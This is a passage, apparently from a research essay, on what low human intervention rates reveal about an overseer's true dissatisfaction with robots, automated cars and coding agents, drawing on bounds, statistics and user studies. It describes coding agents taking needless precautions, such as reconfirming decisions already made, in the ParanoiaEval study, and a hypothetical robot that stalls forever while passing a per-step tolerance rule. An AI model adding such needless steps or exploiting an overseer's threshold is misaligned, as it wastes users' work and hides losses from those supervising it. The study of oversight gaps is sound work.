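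Suppose that the reference policy is optimal, so the first term is zero, and that γ = 0.99, δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.5. The bound is then 0.5 × 0.5/0.01 = 25, out of a maximum value of 100. The threshold of 0.5 is only half a percent of that maximum, but a system that loses that much at half of its steps can lose a quarter of the maximum without giving the overseer a reason to step in.

This is an upper bound. A policy with the fewest possible interventions might be perfect, but it can also lose 25. Suppose the road is curved at half of the steps, whatever the car does. Perfect driving earns 1 at every step, while this car earns 1 on the straights and 0.5 in the curves. Its total value is 75 instead of 100, although no single action loses more than 0.5.

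Luo and colleagues give an even simpler example to show that their bound is tight, meaning that some policy reaches it. The example has only one situation, with a good action worth 1 and a bad action worth 0. If the reference policy picks the good action with probability x, the trained policy can pick it with probability x − δ without exceeding the threshold. (The paper has x + δ here, but the argument needs the minus sign.) With x = 1 and δ = 0.5, the trained policy is worth 50 instead of 100, as the formula says when ε = 1. Because there is only one situation, the two policies differ either at every step or at none, whereas on the curved road they differ at only some steps.

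A higher threshold also makes more policies look equally good. Luo and colleagues prove in an appendix that a policy with the fewest possible interventions at one threshold also has the fewest possible at any higher threshold, although the wording of their lemma reverses the direction. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023) uses the same performance difference lemma as Luo and colleagues to derive a similar bound for a learner supervised by a teacher policy. Its bound is the threshold divided by 1 − γ, which equals the second term of Luo and colleagues' bound if the policies disagree at every step.

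The bound becomes uninformative once it reaches the maximum possible value, because no policy can lose more than that. With an optimal reference policy, this happens at δ × ε = 1. If the reference policy already falls 10 short of the best, it happens at δ × ε = 0.9. The threshold can exceed 1 even though no single reward does, because one bad action, such as dropping the peg, can reduce the rewards at many later steps.

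Luo and colleagues used a relative threshold in their simulations. The simulated overseer was likely to step in when the policy's action was worth less than 97% of the expert's. If the expert's action is worth 100, the overseer tolerates a loss of up to 3, and the bound becomes useless once the policy and the expert disagree at a third of the steps. The trained policies did well on most of the tasks, so the bound was far too pessimistic for those tasks.

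The worst case is still possible under this rule. Suppose a robot could finish its task now and earn 1 per step from then on, for a total of 100. Waiting one step before finishing would reduce the total to 99, a 1% loss that the 97% rule tolerates. The robot has the same choice at the next step, so it can wait forever, pass the test at every step, and earn nothing. This loss of 100 equals the formula's bound for δ = 1 and ε = 1.

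A real person would probably stop that robot, since the people in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues took over once progress had stalled. Theoretical work often leaves out such patience and impatience. The theoretical analysis in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), for example, makes the probability of an intervention depend only on the current situation and action, though the paper's experiments include human reaction delays. The RLIF bound therefore probably overstates how much an overseer would tolerate from a system that stalls. It may be more accurate for one that keeps moving. A car that takes every curve a little too slowly still gets steadily closer to the office, so the driver never sees progress stop.

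### What a yes-or-no record shows about the average

Neither bound assumes anything about how losses are distributed below the threshold. With such an assumption, the count contains some information about the average loss. If a car's losses vary from trip to trip and are usually just below $1, they will sometimes exceed $1, so the intervention rate is some evidence of how high they usually are.

Statisticians have studied this problem in other settings. *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements* (Kipnis and Duchi, 2019) gives the example of a business that wants to know its clients' average income but, to protect their privacy, asks each client only one yes-or-no question, such as whether they earn more than $50,000. An intervention log likewise contains one yes-or-no answer per trip.

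Suppose the commuter's dissatisfaction follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation σ. (It can go below zero on trips where the car drives better than she would have.) An analyst knows σ and her threshold T, and wants to estimate m from the share of trips with an intervention. Let z be the distance from the mean to the threshold in standard deviations:

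z = (T − m)/σ

She steps in on a share 1 − Φ(z) of trips, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution from the earlier formula. The analyst can use that share to solve for z, and then calculate m = T − σz.

The precision of that estimate depends on two things. The first is chance: over n trips, the observed share varies around its true value with variance Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z))/n. The other is how strongly the share responds to the mean. If m rises slightly, the share rises by φ(z)/σ times as much, where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. An error in the share therefore turns into an error in m that is σ/φ(z) times as large. Variances grow with the square of this factor, so the variance of the estimate is approximately

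σ² × Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z)) / (n × φ(z)²)

If the commuter had written down her dissatisfaction in dollars after every trip, the analyst could simply take the average, which has variance σ²/n. Dividing the second variance by the first gives the *efficiency* of the yes-or-no record:

efficiency = φ(z)² / [Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z))]

At an efficiency of 50%, the analyst needs twice as many trips to estimate the mean equally well.

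| z | Share of trips with an intervention | Efficiency | Trips needed to match 100 trips with full ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% | 157 |
| 1 | 16% | 44% | 228 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 13% | 763 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 1.5% | about 6,900 |

The count is least informative about the average when the commuter rarely stops the car. Suppose σ is 30 cents and the car gets slightly worse, raising the mean by 3 cents. If she was stepping in on half of 1,000 trips, the expected number of interventions rises from 500 to 540. Chance alone typically moves this number by about 16, so the change is fairly easy to notice. If she was stepping in on 0.13% of trips, the expected number rises only from 1.3 to 1.9, because very few trips were close enough to the threshold for 3 cents to make a difference. Nobody could distinguish that change from chance.

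Kipnis and Duchi derive the same formula for a fixed threshold. They calculate that even the best threshold, at the mean, multiplies the number of observations needed by π/2, or about 1.57, and that efficiency is below 15% once the threshold is two standard deviations away. They show that an analyst who can move the threshold needs to do so only once, after a first batch of answers, to get close to the best result. The business could do this by asking later clients about a different income. The commuter's threshold depends on the effort of stepping in, so the analyst can't choose it. As the car improves, its average moves further from the threshold and the count becomes less informative. At an intervention rate of 5%, the level at which Chen and colleagues stopped training, the formula gives an efficiency of 22%.

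With no interventions, the method doesn't produce an estimate, because a share of zero corresponds to an infinite z. The analyst can still use the 3/n rule to bound the mean. By that rule, after 1,000 trips without an intervention, the share is below 0.3%, so z is above 2.75 and the mean is below $1 − 2.75σ. If σ is 30 cents, the mean is below 18 cents, far under the $1 floor, and no number of extra trips could show this without the assumption of a bell curve.

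But that result depends on σ, and a zero count contains no information about σ. If σ is 10 cents, the same record shows only that the mean is below 73 cents, and ten times as many trips would lower this limit to just 66 cents. If σ is 3 cents, the limit is 92 cents, which does not rule out a car like car A, whose losses hardly vary. The analyst would have to estimate σ from other data, such as the commuter's ratings of a sample of trips, and those ratings would also show the mean directly.

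An unknown spread can also mislead when there are plenty of interventions. If two cars both have a mean of 40 cents, but σ is 30 cents in one and 60 cents in the other, the commuter will step in on 2.3% of trips in the first and 16% in the second. The second car has more bad trips but is no worse on average. A reader named Mathias made the same point about medical trials in a comment on *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (Erik, 2026), a blog post about researchers who reduce numerical results to yes or no. Erik replied that whether such a difference counts as an error is partly a matter of opinion. For someone who cares mainly about bad trips, the higher rate is useful information.

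The post summarizes a study by Erik, Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell of 21,435 randomized medical trials, of which 14,211 had a yes-or-no outcome and 7,224 a numerical one. The yes-or-no trials had more participants on average, but their results were still less precise and less often statistically significant. Erik and his coauthors conclude that researchers try to make up for the lost information with larger samples but don't enlarge them enough. In many of the yes-or-no trials, the researchers had a number for each patient but discarded it, for example by counting only the patients who improved by a set amount. An intervention log doesn't record such a number in the first place, so someone would have to ask the overseer for it.

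A yes-or-no decision can be based on a measurement with more than two values. Doctors often defend yes-or-no outcomes because they have to decide whether to treat a patient. Another commenter answers that a track coach either picks a runner for the Olympics or doesn't, but still uses a stopwatch that shows more than "fast" and "slow". Similarly, the developer can use ratings in dollars to decide whether to release a new version of the car's software.

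The table leaves out the errors that such ratings would have. If the errors varied as much as the dissatisfaction, the analyst would need twice as many rated trips. At an intervention rate of 50%, the count would then need fewer trips than the ratings, provided the commuter applied her threshold exactly. At 2.3% it would still need almost four times as many, and at 0.13% about 34 times as many.

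## Testing a low count against known preferences

The formulas for a zero count give an upper bound on how dissatisfied an overseer could be without intervening. To measure how dissatisfied an overseer actually is when the count is low, researchers need to know the overseer's preferences exactly. They can't know a real person's preferences that well, but they can write a reward function for a simulated overseer, train a policy until that overseer rarely intervenes, and then score the policy with the same function.

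Chen and colleagues did this in one of their tests of MEReQ.

### A robot arm and a wine bottle

In this test, a simulated robot arm pushes a wine bottle across a table to a goal. The bottle and the goal start in random places, and each run lasts 100 steps. The overseer, which the paper calls the expert, is a second policy. Its reward at each step is

−(tool-to-bottle distance) − (bottle-to-goal distance) − 0.2 × (control effort) − w × (tool height)

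Each of the four features has a maximum of 1. The two distances reach it at 30 cm, control effort when the arm accelerates at 5 mm/s², and height when the tool is 10 cm above the table. The original policy was trained on only the first three terms, so it pushed the bottle at any height. The expert also wants the tool low, because a bottle pushed near the top can tip over, and w is the weight the expert gives to keeping the tool low.

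A separate, handwritten rule determines when the expert takes over. It does so if the bottle is still at least 3 cm from the goal and one of these conditions has held for five steps in a row:

- after step 20, the tool is more than 3 cm above the table;
- after step 40, the bottle has moved less than 0.1 cm in the last step.

A policy can therefore lose a lot of reward without a takeover. Suppose the tool is low and already touching the bottle, which is 24 cm from the goal. One policy pushes it 0.6 cm per step and arrives after 40 steps, while another pushes it 0.24 cm per step and needs all 100. The bottle keeps moving in both runs, so the expert never takes over. But the penalty for the bottle's distance from the goal adds up to about 16 points in the first run and 40 in the second.

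Chen and colleagues compared MEReQ with five other training methods. MEReQ-NP is MEReQ without the step that treats the early part of each undisturbed stretch as approved. MaxEnt infers the expert's whole reward, not just its difference from the original one, and starts with a random policy. MaxEnt-FT does the same but starts with the original policy. HG-DAgger-FT and IWR-FT copy the expert's corrections.

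The researchers trained each method with eight random seeds and picked policy versions with an intervention rate of at most 10%. They then let each policy complete 100 runs on its own. A developer who accepted any rate up to 10% would have passed all six methods.

The table shows the average reward per run and how far it falls short of the expert's −115.9. The last three columns give the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how often a feature takes each value under the trained policy and under the expert. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different.

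| Method | Mean reward | Shortfall | Divergence in tool height | Divergence in bottle-to-goal distance | Divergence in control effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEReQ | −140.5 | 24.6 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| HG-DAgger-FT | −157.5 | 41.6 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| MEReQ-NP | −184.7 | 68.8 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| MaxEnt-FT | −214.1 | 98.2 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| IWR-FT | −228.1 | 112.2 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
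| MaxEnt | −231.1 | 115.2 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The largest shortfall is about 4.7 times the smallest. The number of expert-controlled steps each method needed to get down to a rate of 10% does not reliably predict its reward either. MEReQ-NP and MaxEnt-FT needed almost the same number on average (2,621 and 2,636), but their rewards differ by 29 points.

All six policies were closer to the expert in tool height, which can trigger a takeover, than in control effort, which cannot. This is what one would expect if training on interventions mainly fixes the faults that cause them. Chen and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. They use the divergences to show that MEReQ comes closest to the expert, and the comparison with the takeover rule is a further reading of their tables. The pattern also has an exception. The distance between tool and bottle plays no direct part in the rule either, yet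 its divergence was only 0.24 to 0.30. (The arm can't keep the bottle moving without staying close to it, so the rule may enforce this indirectly.)

Control effort can't explain most of the lost reward. Its weight is only 0.2, so over 100 steps it can lower a policy's reward by at most 20 points, and five of the six shortfalls are above 40. The ranking by reward follows the bottle's distance from the goal much more closely than it follows control effort. HG-DAgger-FT has the worst match on control effort but ranks second on both reward and bottle-to-goal distance. The takeover rule checks progress only crudely, by whether the bottle has nearly stopped, so slow pushing may account for part of the loss.

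### How far the result reaches

The intervention rates were all at or below 10% but may have differed, so some of the difference in reward may come from policies that needed less help. Rewards also varied from run to run, with standard deviations of 31 to 56 points for the six methods and 26 for the expert. MEReQ's shortfall of 25 points is smaller than any of these standard deviations, while MaxEnt's shortfall of 115 points is more than twice its own standard deviation.

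Also, nobody took over during the test runs. In training, the expert could free a stuck bottle within a few steps, but in the test it could stay stuck until the run ended. Some of the missing reward therefore comes from failures that the expert would have noticed and corrected, and that the intervention rate did reflect.

The largest limitation is that the expert isn't a person. Its takeover rule checks for two symptoms and doesn't add up the loss, whereas a human overseer might get annoyed by a slow bottle and push it along. Chen and colleagues used a rule closer to a loss threshold in their simulated highway task, where the car has five possible actions and the expert wants it in the rightmost lane. The expert takes over when, for two steps in a row, the car picks an action that the expert would have chosen less than about 20% of the time. As in MILE, an action's probability is proportional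 to e raised to its value. If the expert would choose one action 80% of the time and the car picks another that the expert would choose 20% of the time, the car's action is worse by ln 4, or about 1.4. The expert loses 0.5 per step when the car drives in the leftmost lane instead of the rightmost, so it tolerates a loss equal to nearly three steps in the wrong lane. But Chen and colleagues compared rewards only in the bottle task.

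Spencer and colleagues simulated an expert with a known cost function for driving a small car and varied only how high the cost had to be before the expert took over. With a very high threshold, the expert almost never intervened and the car learned little, so it still drove badly by the expert's own standard. The low intervention count resulted from the high threshold and was not evidence of good driving. A very low threshold also slowed learning, because the expert prevented the mistakes from which the car could have learned.

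### The case for "good enough"

A critic could object that the bottle experiment assumes its conclusion. Chen and colleagues wrote a reward that penalizes every extra centimeter, so every departure from the ideal counts as a loss. A person who wants the bottle at the goal may not care whether it arrives at step 50 or step 80, and surely has no opinion about accelerations of a few millimeters per second squared. For that person, much of the 115-point shortfall would not exist.

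Spencer and colleagues take this position and also give a practical argument for it. A robot has to ask the expert everywhere to learn the best action everywhere, but it only needs to find the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable to learn what is good enough. With a real model car, their method learned to take a corner without collisions from 311 steps of expert control, while behavioral cloning still hadn't learned to after 1,680. The extra questions would be wasted effort if users have no preferences inside the boundary.

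The bottle experiment gives this position some support. MEReQ and MEReQ-NP differ only in whether they treat undisturbed behavior as approved, and MEReQ's shortfall was about a third as large as MEReQ-NP's. Chen and colleagues explain that the extra data make training more stable when interventions are rare. Whatever the reason, treating undisturbed behavior as approved brought the policy closer to the expert's true reward, which would be surprising if the lack of an intervention contained no information.

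The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon described a similar way of deciding in the 1950s and called it *satisficing*. A satisficer sets a standard and takes the first option that meets it, without searching for the best one. In the simplest version, all options that meet the standard are equally good. Simon also thought that people raise their standards when satisfactory options are easy to find and lower them when they are hard to find. A driver who has stopped intervening may therefore have lowered their standard.

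People can satisfice for different reasons. Suppose a man selling his house accepts the first offer above $300,000. He may not care about getting more, or he may want $320,000 but not think it's worth waiting for. To find out which, someone would have to offer him both prices at the same time.

### A choice that costs nothing

The same test works for an overseer. Suppose the commuter's car has taken a curve at 70 km/h on some trips and at 78 on others, and she has never intervened at either speed. Now a screen shows her two buttons before each trip, one for each speed, and she must press one to set off. Neither speed is the default, and the buttons swap places at random. Both choices take the same effort, so her intervention cost can't affect which one she picks.

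If a driver doesn't care whether the car takes the curve at 70 or 78 and picks at random, the chance that she chooses the same speed at least nine times out of ten is about 2%. If she loses 40 cents whenever the car takes the curve at 70, she should choose 78 almost every time. The researchers have to look at each driver separately, because if half of all drivers always choose 70 and the other half always choose 78, the total is an even split, as if nobody cared.

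A driver who doesn't care may also keep pressing the same button out of habit. To check for this, the researchers could pay drivers 5 cents for choosing one option on some trips and the other option on the rest. An indifferent driver should choose whichever option pays, while the commuter with the 40-cent loss should choose 78 either way. The payment also outweighs preferences too small to matter. A driver who chooses unpredictably, regardless of the payment, fits neither pattern. She may find the options hard to compare, for example because one is faster and the other smoother.

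The answer could well differ between tasks. The same person might have no preference about how a robot pushes a bottle but a strong one about how her car takes a curve.

### Ratings of behavior that nobody stopped

Repeated ratings come close to this test, because a person who sees no difference between two behaviors has no reason to prefer the same one each time. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) describes an experiment in which 32 people continuously rated their comfort during automated driving. The car drove in a calm or a dynamic style, with or without a pedestrian, and each person experienced all four combinations twice. The two sets of ratings mostly agreed reasonably well. The pedestrian made no difference to comfort when the car drove calmly but led to the most severe discomfort when it drove dynamically. Software that reads emotions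 from faces could not tell when people felt unsafe, so an engineer watching them on camera might have missed it too.

In a simulator study of rural roads, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), people likewise rated a sporty automated style lower for trust and comfort than a passive one. These experiments show that people have graded opinions about automated driving. But some of the drivers might have taken over from the more aggressive car, so the experiments don't show that the differences lie within the range people tolerate.

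To settle that, researchers need takeovers and ratings from the same people, which the Porsche commuters provided. Only nine of the 17 said they were satisfied with the car in general, but 13 were satisfied with it outside the situations in which they had intervened. This fits the view of Schwager and colleagues that drivers correct most of what they dislike. But only four of those 13 strongly agreed that they were satisfied, and each driver gave a single answer for a whole week, so researchers can't use the answers to compare one uncorrected curve with another.

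Ma and Zhang collected more detailed data by putting 32 people through twelve driving scenarios in a fully automated vehicle that drove either aggressively or defensively, and studied their trust, acceptance and takeovers. *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation* (2022) also examines both survey answers and takeover behavior, in a simulator. In data of this kind, a lack of takeovers is good evidence of satisfaction if nearly all the ratings from scenarios without a takeover are at the top of the scale, but not if those ratings are spread out.

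Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParanoiaEval*, asked 20 experienced developers to rate 800 runs in which a coding agent had completed its task without anyone interrupting it and had passed the tests. In half of the runs, the agent had also taken needless precautions, such as asking the user to confirm a decision that the user had already made. On a scale from 1 to 5, the developers gave these runs an average of 2.58, and they would have accepted 38% of them without changes. They gave the other runs an average of 3.85 and would have accepted 78%. Even runs with only minor needless work averaged 3.05.

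Two developers rated each run, and their agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If developers didn't distinguish between runs that pass the tests, their ratings should have agreed much less. However, they were instructed to consider maintainability, running time and the corrections needed, so some of the agreement may come from these shared criteria. They also weren't supervising the agents, so nobody knows which runs they would have stopped.

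Records of real use show how often people object without interrupting. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from programmers who had agreed to share their logs. In the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. After 45.7% of turns, they let it finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. A count of interruptions would miss about nine out of ten of these objections. Objecting is easier once the agent has stopped, because the user is about to write the next message anyway. But the user can also see the finished work by then, so lower effort may not explain the whole difference. The figures also depend on a language model's labeling of which messages were objections.

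Some dissatisfaction doesn't appear even in the next message. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) studied 107 conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. They tested whether software could identify these cases from the user's next message. The best method scored about 33% on a measure where guessing would score 17.8%. One dissatisfied user replied "SHORTER", which is hard to tell from an ordinary request. The data set was small, and better methods may find more, but many of these users gave little sign of what they thought.

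Researchers can instead ask users for their opinions. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) had a coding platform invite users to give one to five stars each time the agent finished a piece of work, whether or not anything had gone wrong. The average was 4.07, but users rated only about 5% of interactions, and those who gave ratings had usually sent the agent more messages than those who didn't. Rating takes effort too, so voluntary ratings can leave out people with mild opinions, just as intervention counts do.

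## Measuring where people's thresholds lie

A clean record is consistent with any loss below the commuter's threshold, so a developer needs an estimate of that threshold to interpret the record. Researchers can estimate it directly by choosing a system's faults in advance, having people supervise the system, and recording which faults those people correct and how soon.

### A poor robot and a good one

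In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people at Yale supervise a robot arm. The arm's task was to pick up 64 colored shapes, one at a time, and carry each to a hole of the same color. Participants could grab the arm and guide it at any moment. Without corrections, the robot would have succeeded in 25% of trials for half of the participants and in 75% for the other half. In half of the planned failures it headed for a hole of the wrong color, and in the rest it missed the holes altogether. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often. Neither was true (everyone received the full bonus), but both claims gave people a reason to correct every failure.

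The researchers also varied how the arm moved. "Predictable" motion took a short, efficient path, "legible" motion exaggerated its direction so an observer could guess the target early, and "illegible" motion started toward the wrong targets. When someone grabbed the arm, the researchers calculated which targets the arm's movement so far had made plausible and how far those targets diverged from the correct one. A smaller divergence means the robot seemed closer to doing the right thing.

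| | Poor robot (25%) | Good robot (75%) |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence when corrected, legible motion | 0.0075 | 0.0047 |
| Divergence when corrected, predictable motion | 0.0078 | 0.0051 |
| Share of path still ahead, legible motion | 4% | 16% |
| Share of path still ahead, predictable motion | 5% | 14% |
| Needed corrections missed (as published) | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes corrected needlessly | 2.0% | 9.8% |

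People corrected the good robot sooner and at a smaller divergence. Wang and colleagues had instead expected people to trust the good robot, give it more time and miss more of its failures, and to correct the poor one needlessly. Their explanation is that people expect a lot of a good robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give a poor one the "benefit of the doubt". If so, a commuter used to a rough car may let it take a curve slowly when she would correct a smoother car for doing the same. Her threshold would then depend on the car's record as well as on her preferences and the effort of pressing the pedal.

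Other explanations are possible. By the published rates, nearly a quarter of the corrections to the good robot, but fewer than one in 100 of those to the poor robot, interrupted a movement toward the correct hole, when the divergence should have been low. If the divergence was close to zero in those cases, the good robot's average for needed corrections with legible motion would be about 0.006, closer to the poor robot's 0.0075. Waiting may also have saved work, because a person who expected to correct three trials out of four could let the arm carry the shape most of the way and then push it the last few centimeters. The statistical tests treated 1,950 corrections by 60 people as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

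### Failures that nobody corrected

When a person misses a robot's failure, the log has no record of it. The paper's published miss rates don't match its correction totals. Thirty people each supervised the poor robot for 64 trials, in which it would have failed 1,440 times and succeeded 480 times without correction. If they missed 11.3% of the failures and needlessly corrected 2.0% of the successes, they made about 1,290 corrections, but the appendix lists 1,411. For the good robot, the same calculation gives about 610, but the appendix lists 539. Swapping the two miss rates, so that people missed 2.8% of the poor robot's failures and 11.3% of the good robot's, gives about 1,410 and 570, which are much closer to the listed totals.

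The paper also reports that 4.1% of the poor robot's uncorrected trials and 7.1% of the good robot's were going to fail. The published missed rates imply about 26% for the poor robot and 1% for the good one. Swapping the missed rates between the robots gives 8% and 4%, which are close to the paper's figures but reversed. A simple explanation, which only the raw data can confirm or rule out, is that the paper swapped the two robots' figures in both measures. If so, people did miss more of the good robot's failures, as Wang and colleagues had predicted.

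Whichever robot each rate belongs to, people missed some failures even though they were watching for them and expected to earn more by preventing them. At these rates, missed failures matter less than tolerated losses. If the commuter misses one in ten of the faults that exceed her threshold, the upper limit on her mean loss after 1,000 clean trips rises only from $1.30 to $1.33. But the participants supervised the robot for about an hour, and a driver who has used the same car for two years may pay less attention.

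### Stalled progress

Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight people supervising robots that were still learning, in 24 training runs on three simulated tasks. For each task, they also trained a reference policy and used it to estimate the value of every situation and action. If people compared single actions with a fixed threshold, their takeovers should have coincided with unusually bad actions by the robot, but they did not.

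They followed stalled progress instead, and this held for all eight people. The researchers measure progress by how much the value of the situation has risen over the last k steps, and propose this model:

progress = V(now) − V(k steps ago)

chance of stepping in = α if progress < δ, and β otherwise

Here δ is a threshold on progress, and α and β are probabilities. The robot earns a reward only when it completes the task, so V mostly reflects how many steps remain. Suppose each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. V is then 0.37 when the robot is 100 steps from finishing. If the robot works well for 32 steps, V rises to 0.50, but if it fumbles with the object and gets no closer, V stays at 0.37 and progress is zero.

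The researchers tried values of k up to 32 and kept the single combination of k and δ that best predicted interventions across all people and tasks. They then compared the model with two others on data they had set aside.

| Model | Predicted interventions that were real | Real interventions that the model predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Loss from the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
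| Random, at people's actual rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

The progress model did best, but more than four in five of its alarms came when nobody stepped in. It still leaves out much of what determines exactly when people take over.

In another test, four people supervised the training of six learning methods on two tasks, and the researchers ranked the methods by their final success rates. They then repeated the training with simulated overseers. The overseer that followed the progress model produced the same ranking as the real people, which a random ordering would have a 1 in 720 chance of doing. The overseer that judged single actions favored HG-DAgger too much. This is good evidence that the progress model is useful for choosing between learning methods, though the test was small. It is weaker evidence about how people decide, because different decision rules could lead to the same ranking.

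The instructions also limit what the study shows about people's own thresholds. Participants were told to step in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress, so the protocol may have produced part of the finding. Korkmaz and Bıyık, by contrast, did not tell the people supervising their robot arm how often to intervene.

A rule based on progress is still a kind of threshold, but it applies to losses accumulated over time. A robot that makes no progress for 30 steps loses a little at each step, and its missing progress is roughly the sum of those losses. An overseer who follows this rule may tolerate a robot that is always somewhat slow, as long as its progress stays above δ.

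People respond to more than progress. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used data from 7,435 trials in which 120 people supervised the Yale robot and made 3,585 corrections. They trained one model to predict when people would step in, using seven features of the robot's motion, such as whether it was heading straight for the target and whether it changed direction. Another model used only the path's efficiency. The seven-feature model predicted corrections better, and removing any one feature never drastically reduced its accuracy. Wang et al. conclude that people's decisions depend on the preceding motion as well as the current situation. However, both models had access to the whole path, so the comparison mainly shows that people react to more than inefficiency.

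### How long people wait

Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *When Bayesians take over*, model a parent who watches a child struggle with a task and has to decide when to do it for them. The child makes one attempt per second. The parent doesn't know the chance that an attempt will succeed, and lowers their estimate after every failure. Each attempt costs the parent r_c in time and frustration. If the child succeeds, the parent gains r_success, which includes what the child learns from doing it alone. Taking over also completes the task but brings a smaller reward, r_takeover. The parent's estimate after f failures is

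α/(α + β + f)

where α and β now describe the parent's initial belief. With α = β = 1, the parent starts at 50%. Because the estimate only falls, the best policy comes down to a simple rule, which is to keep waiting as long as

α/(α + β + f) × (r_success − r_takeover) > r_c

This gives a waiting time for the commuter whose car hangs back. Every ten seconds of delay costs her 10 cents, and she does best to wait while she thinks the car has more than a 10% chance of speeding up in the next ten seconds. If she starts at 50%, her estimate falls to 10% after eight ten-second periods, so she steps in after about 80 seconds, having lost 80 cents. If she trusts the car less and starts at 20% (α = 1, β = 4), she steps in after about 50 seconds.

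To test the model, the researchers asked 60 parents and their four- and five-year-old children to put hockey gear on the child, a job with 11 steps. Half the parents first read a note saying that getting dressed teaches children life skills. The other half read that it would help the child engage with the museum where the study took place. Parents took over more often on harder steps and when they rated their child as less capable, and less often if they had read about life skills. Difficulty affected how often parents took over mainly when they thought their child was unskilled. The parents gave their ratings afterward, so some may have rated their child lower because the child had just needed help. But the researchers assigned the notes at random, so the note's effect is good evidence that a few sentences can change how readily people step in.

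This agrees with the Yale result on how often people intervene. Parents intervened more with less capable children, and the Yale participants corrected the poor robot about 47 times each and the good one about 18 times. Shachnai and colleagues report how often parents took over, not how soon. The distinction matters because the Yale participants were more lenient with the poor robot even though they corrected it more often. A weak performer can get more interventions in total even from an overseer who waits longer before each one.

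### What is at stake and how easy it is to step in

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, varied what people could lose. They showed 231 people online videos of a robot clearing a table. As the robot reached for each object, participants could let it continue or pick up the object themselves. The researchers told participants the points in advance.

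| | Bottle | Can of fish | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cost of stepping in here is the reward the person would have earned if the robot had succeeded. Someone who wanted the most points would always let the robot try the bottle, but would let it try the can only if its chance of success was above two thirds, and the glass only if that chance was above three quarters. The researchers expected people to behave roughly like this. In one of their studies, inexperienced participants did stop the robot from moving the glass, although it could handle every object on the table.

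They then tested whether the order of the objects mattered, with 201 people online and 20 who worked with a real robot. One version of the robot started with the glass, and another moved the bottles first to build trust. Both always succeeded, but people intervened significantly less often with the version that started with the bottles. An engineer who saw only the counts might have concluded that this version was more capable.

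A robot's good record made people more lenient in this experiment and apparently stricter in the one at Yale, perhaps because the overseers faced different decisions. Before the robot lifts the glass, a person can only guess whether the robot will drop it, and past successes make a drop seem less likely. At Yale, people could often see the arm heading for the wrong place, and experience with a good robot may have made such an error less acceptable.

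Few experiments have varied the effort of correcting a system while keeping its faults the same. The closest may be *Automation Accuracy Is Good, but High Controllability May Be Better* (Roy and colleagues, 2019), in which 750 people played a game with an unreliable automated tool. The researchers varied the tool's accuracy and how easily people could change its results by hand. According to *Intro to HCI 20 Automation*, a university course text, people operated a simulated crane, and their choice between the automation and manual control depended on how accurate they thought it was and how easy it was to do the job themselves.

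When changing the result was easy, people were equally satisfied even if the automation was very inaccurate. Many interventions may therefore mean only that intervening is easy, and users may not mind. But the participants repaired a result or tried again rather than interrupting a system while it worked, and the experiment didn't measure how large a fault they would accept at each level of effort.

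### Differences between people

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* comes close to testing individual thresholds because all 27 participants saw the same failures. They watched four recordings of a robot exploring tunnels, and the researchers had planted a failure in each, such as the robot getting stuck in a narrow passage. Participants could intervene once per recording by setting a new destination for the robot, after which the recording stopped.

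The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 people with some experience and the five with a lot. Those with more experience tended to wait until the robot was near the planted failure or had reached it. In the parents' model, they would be people who think the robot is more likely to recover. The novices were as confident in their interventions as the most experienced group, but when the researchers continued the simulation, the robot explored no more ground after a novice's help than it did alone. Novices would therefore produce more log entries for the same robot, many of which would not mark a useful correction.

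In one recording the planted fault was less visible. The robot didn't get stuck, but late in the run it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short unexplored one. Only a few people noticed and corrected this. The others may have failed to recognize the detour as a mistake rather than tolerated it.

The comparison is uncertain because it included few experienced operators, and people may have held back because they were allowed only one intervention. The Yale data also suggest large differences between individuals. On average, people needlessly corrected 9.8% of the good robot's successes, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. Since nobody can have a rate below zero, a few people probably made most of these corrections.

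### Planting flaws of known size

A developer can measure thresholds for a particular system with a small experiment. For the commuter's car, the experiment could be run in a simulator, using curves that the car takes too slowly.

1. Choose about six sizes of flaw, from none to severe, such as 0, 3, 6, 10, 15 and 25 km/h below the driver's preferred speed.
2. Find out what each size costs this driver in dollars. Before some drives, give her the two-button choice between the slow curve and her preferred one, and offer her money to take the slow one. The payment at which she switches is her loss.
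3. On other drives, plant the flaws in random order among ordinary curves. Give her the normal controls, tell her to drive as she usually would, and record whether she steps in.
4. Fit a curve that gives the probability of an intervention at each loss.

A suitable curve is

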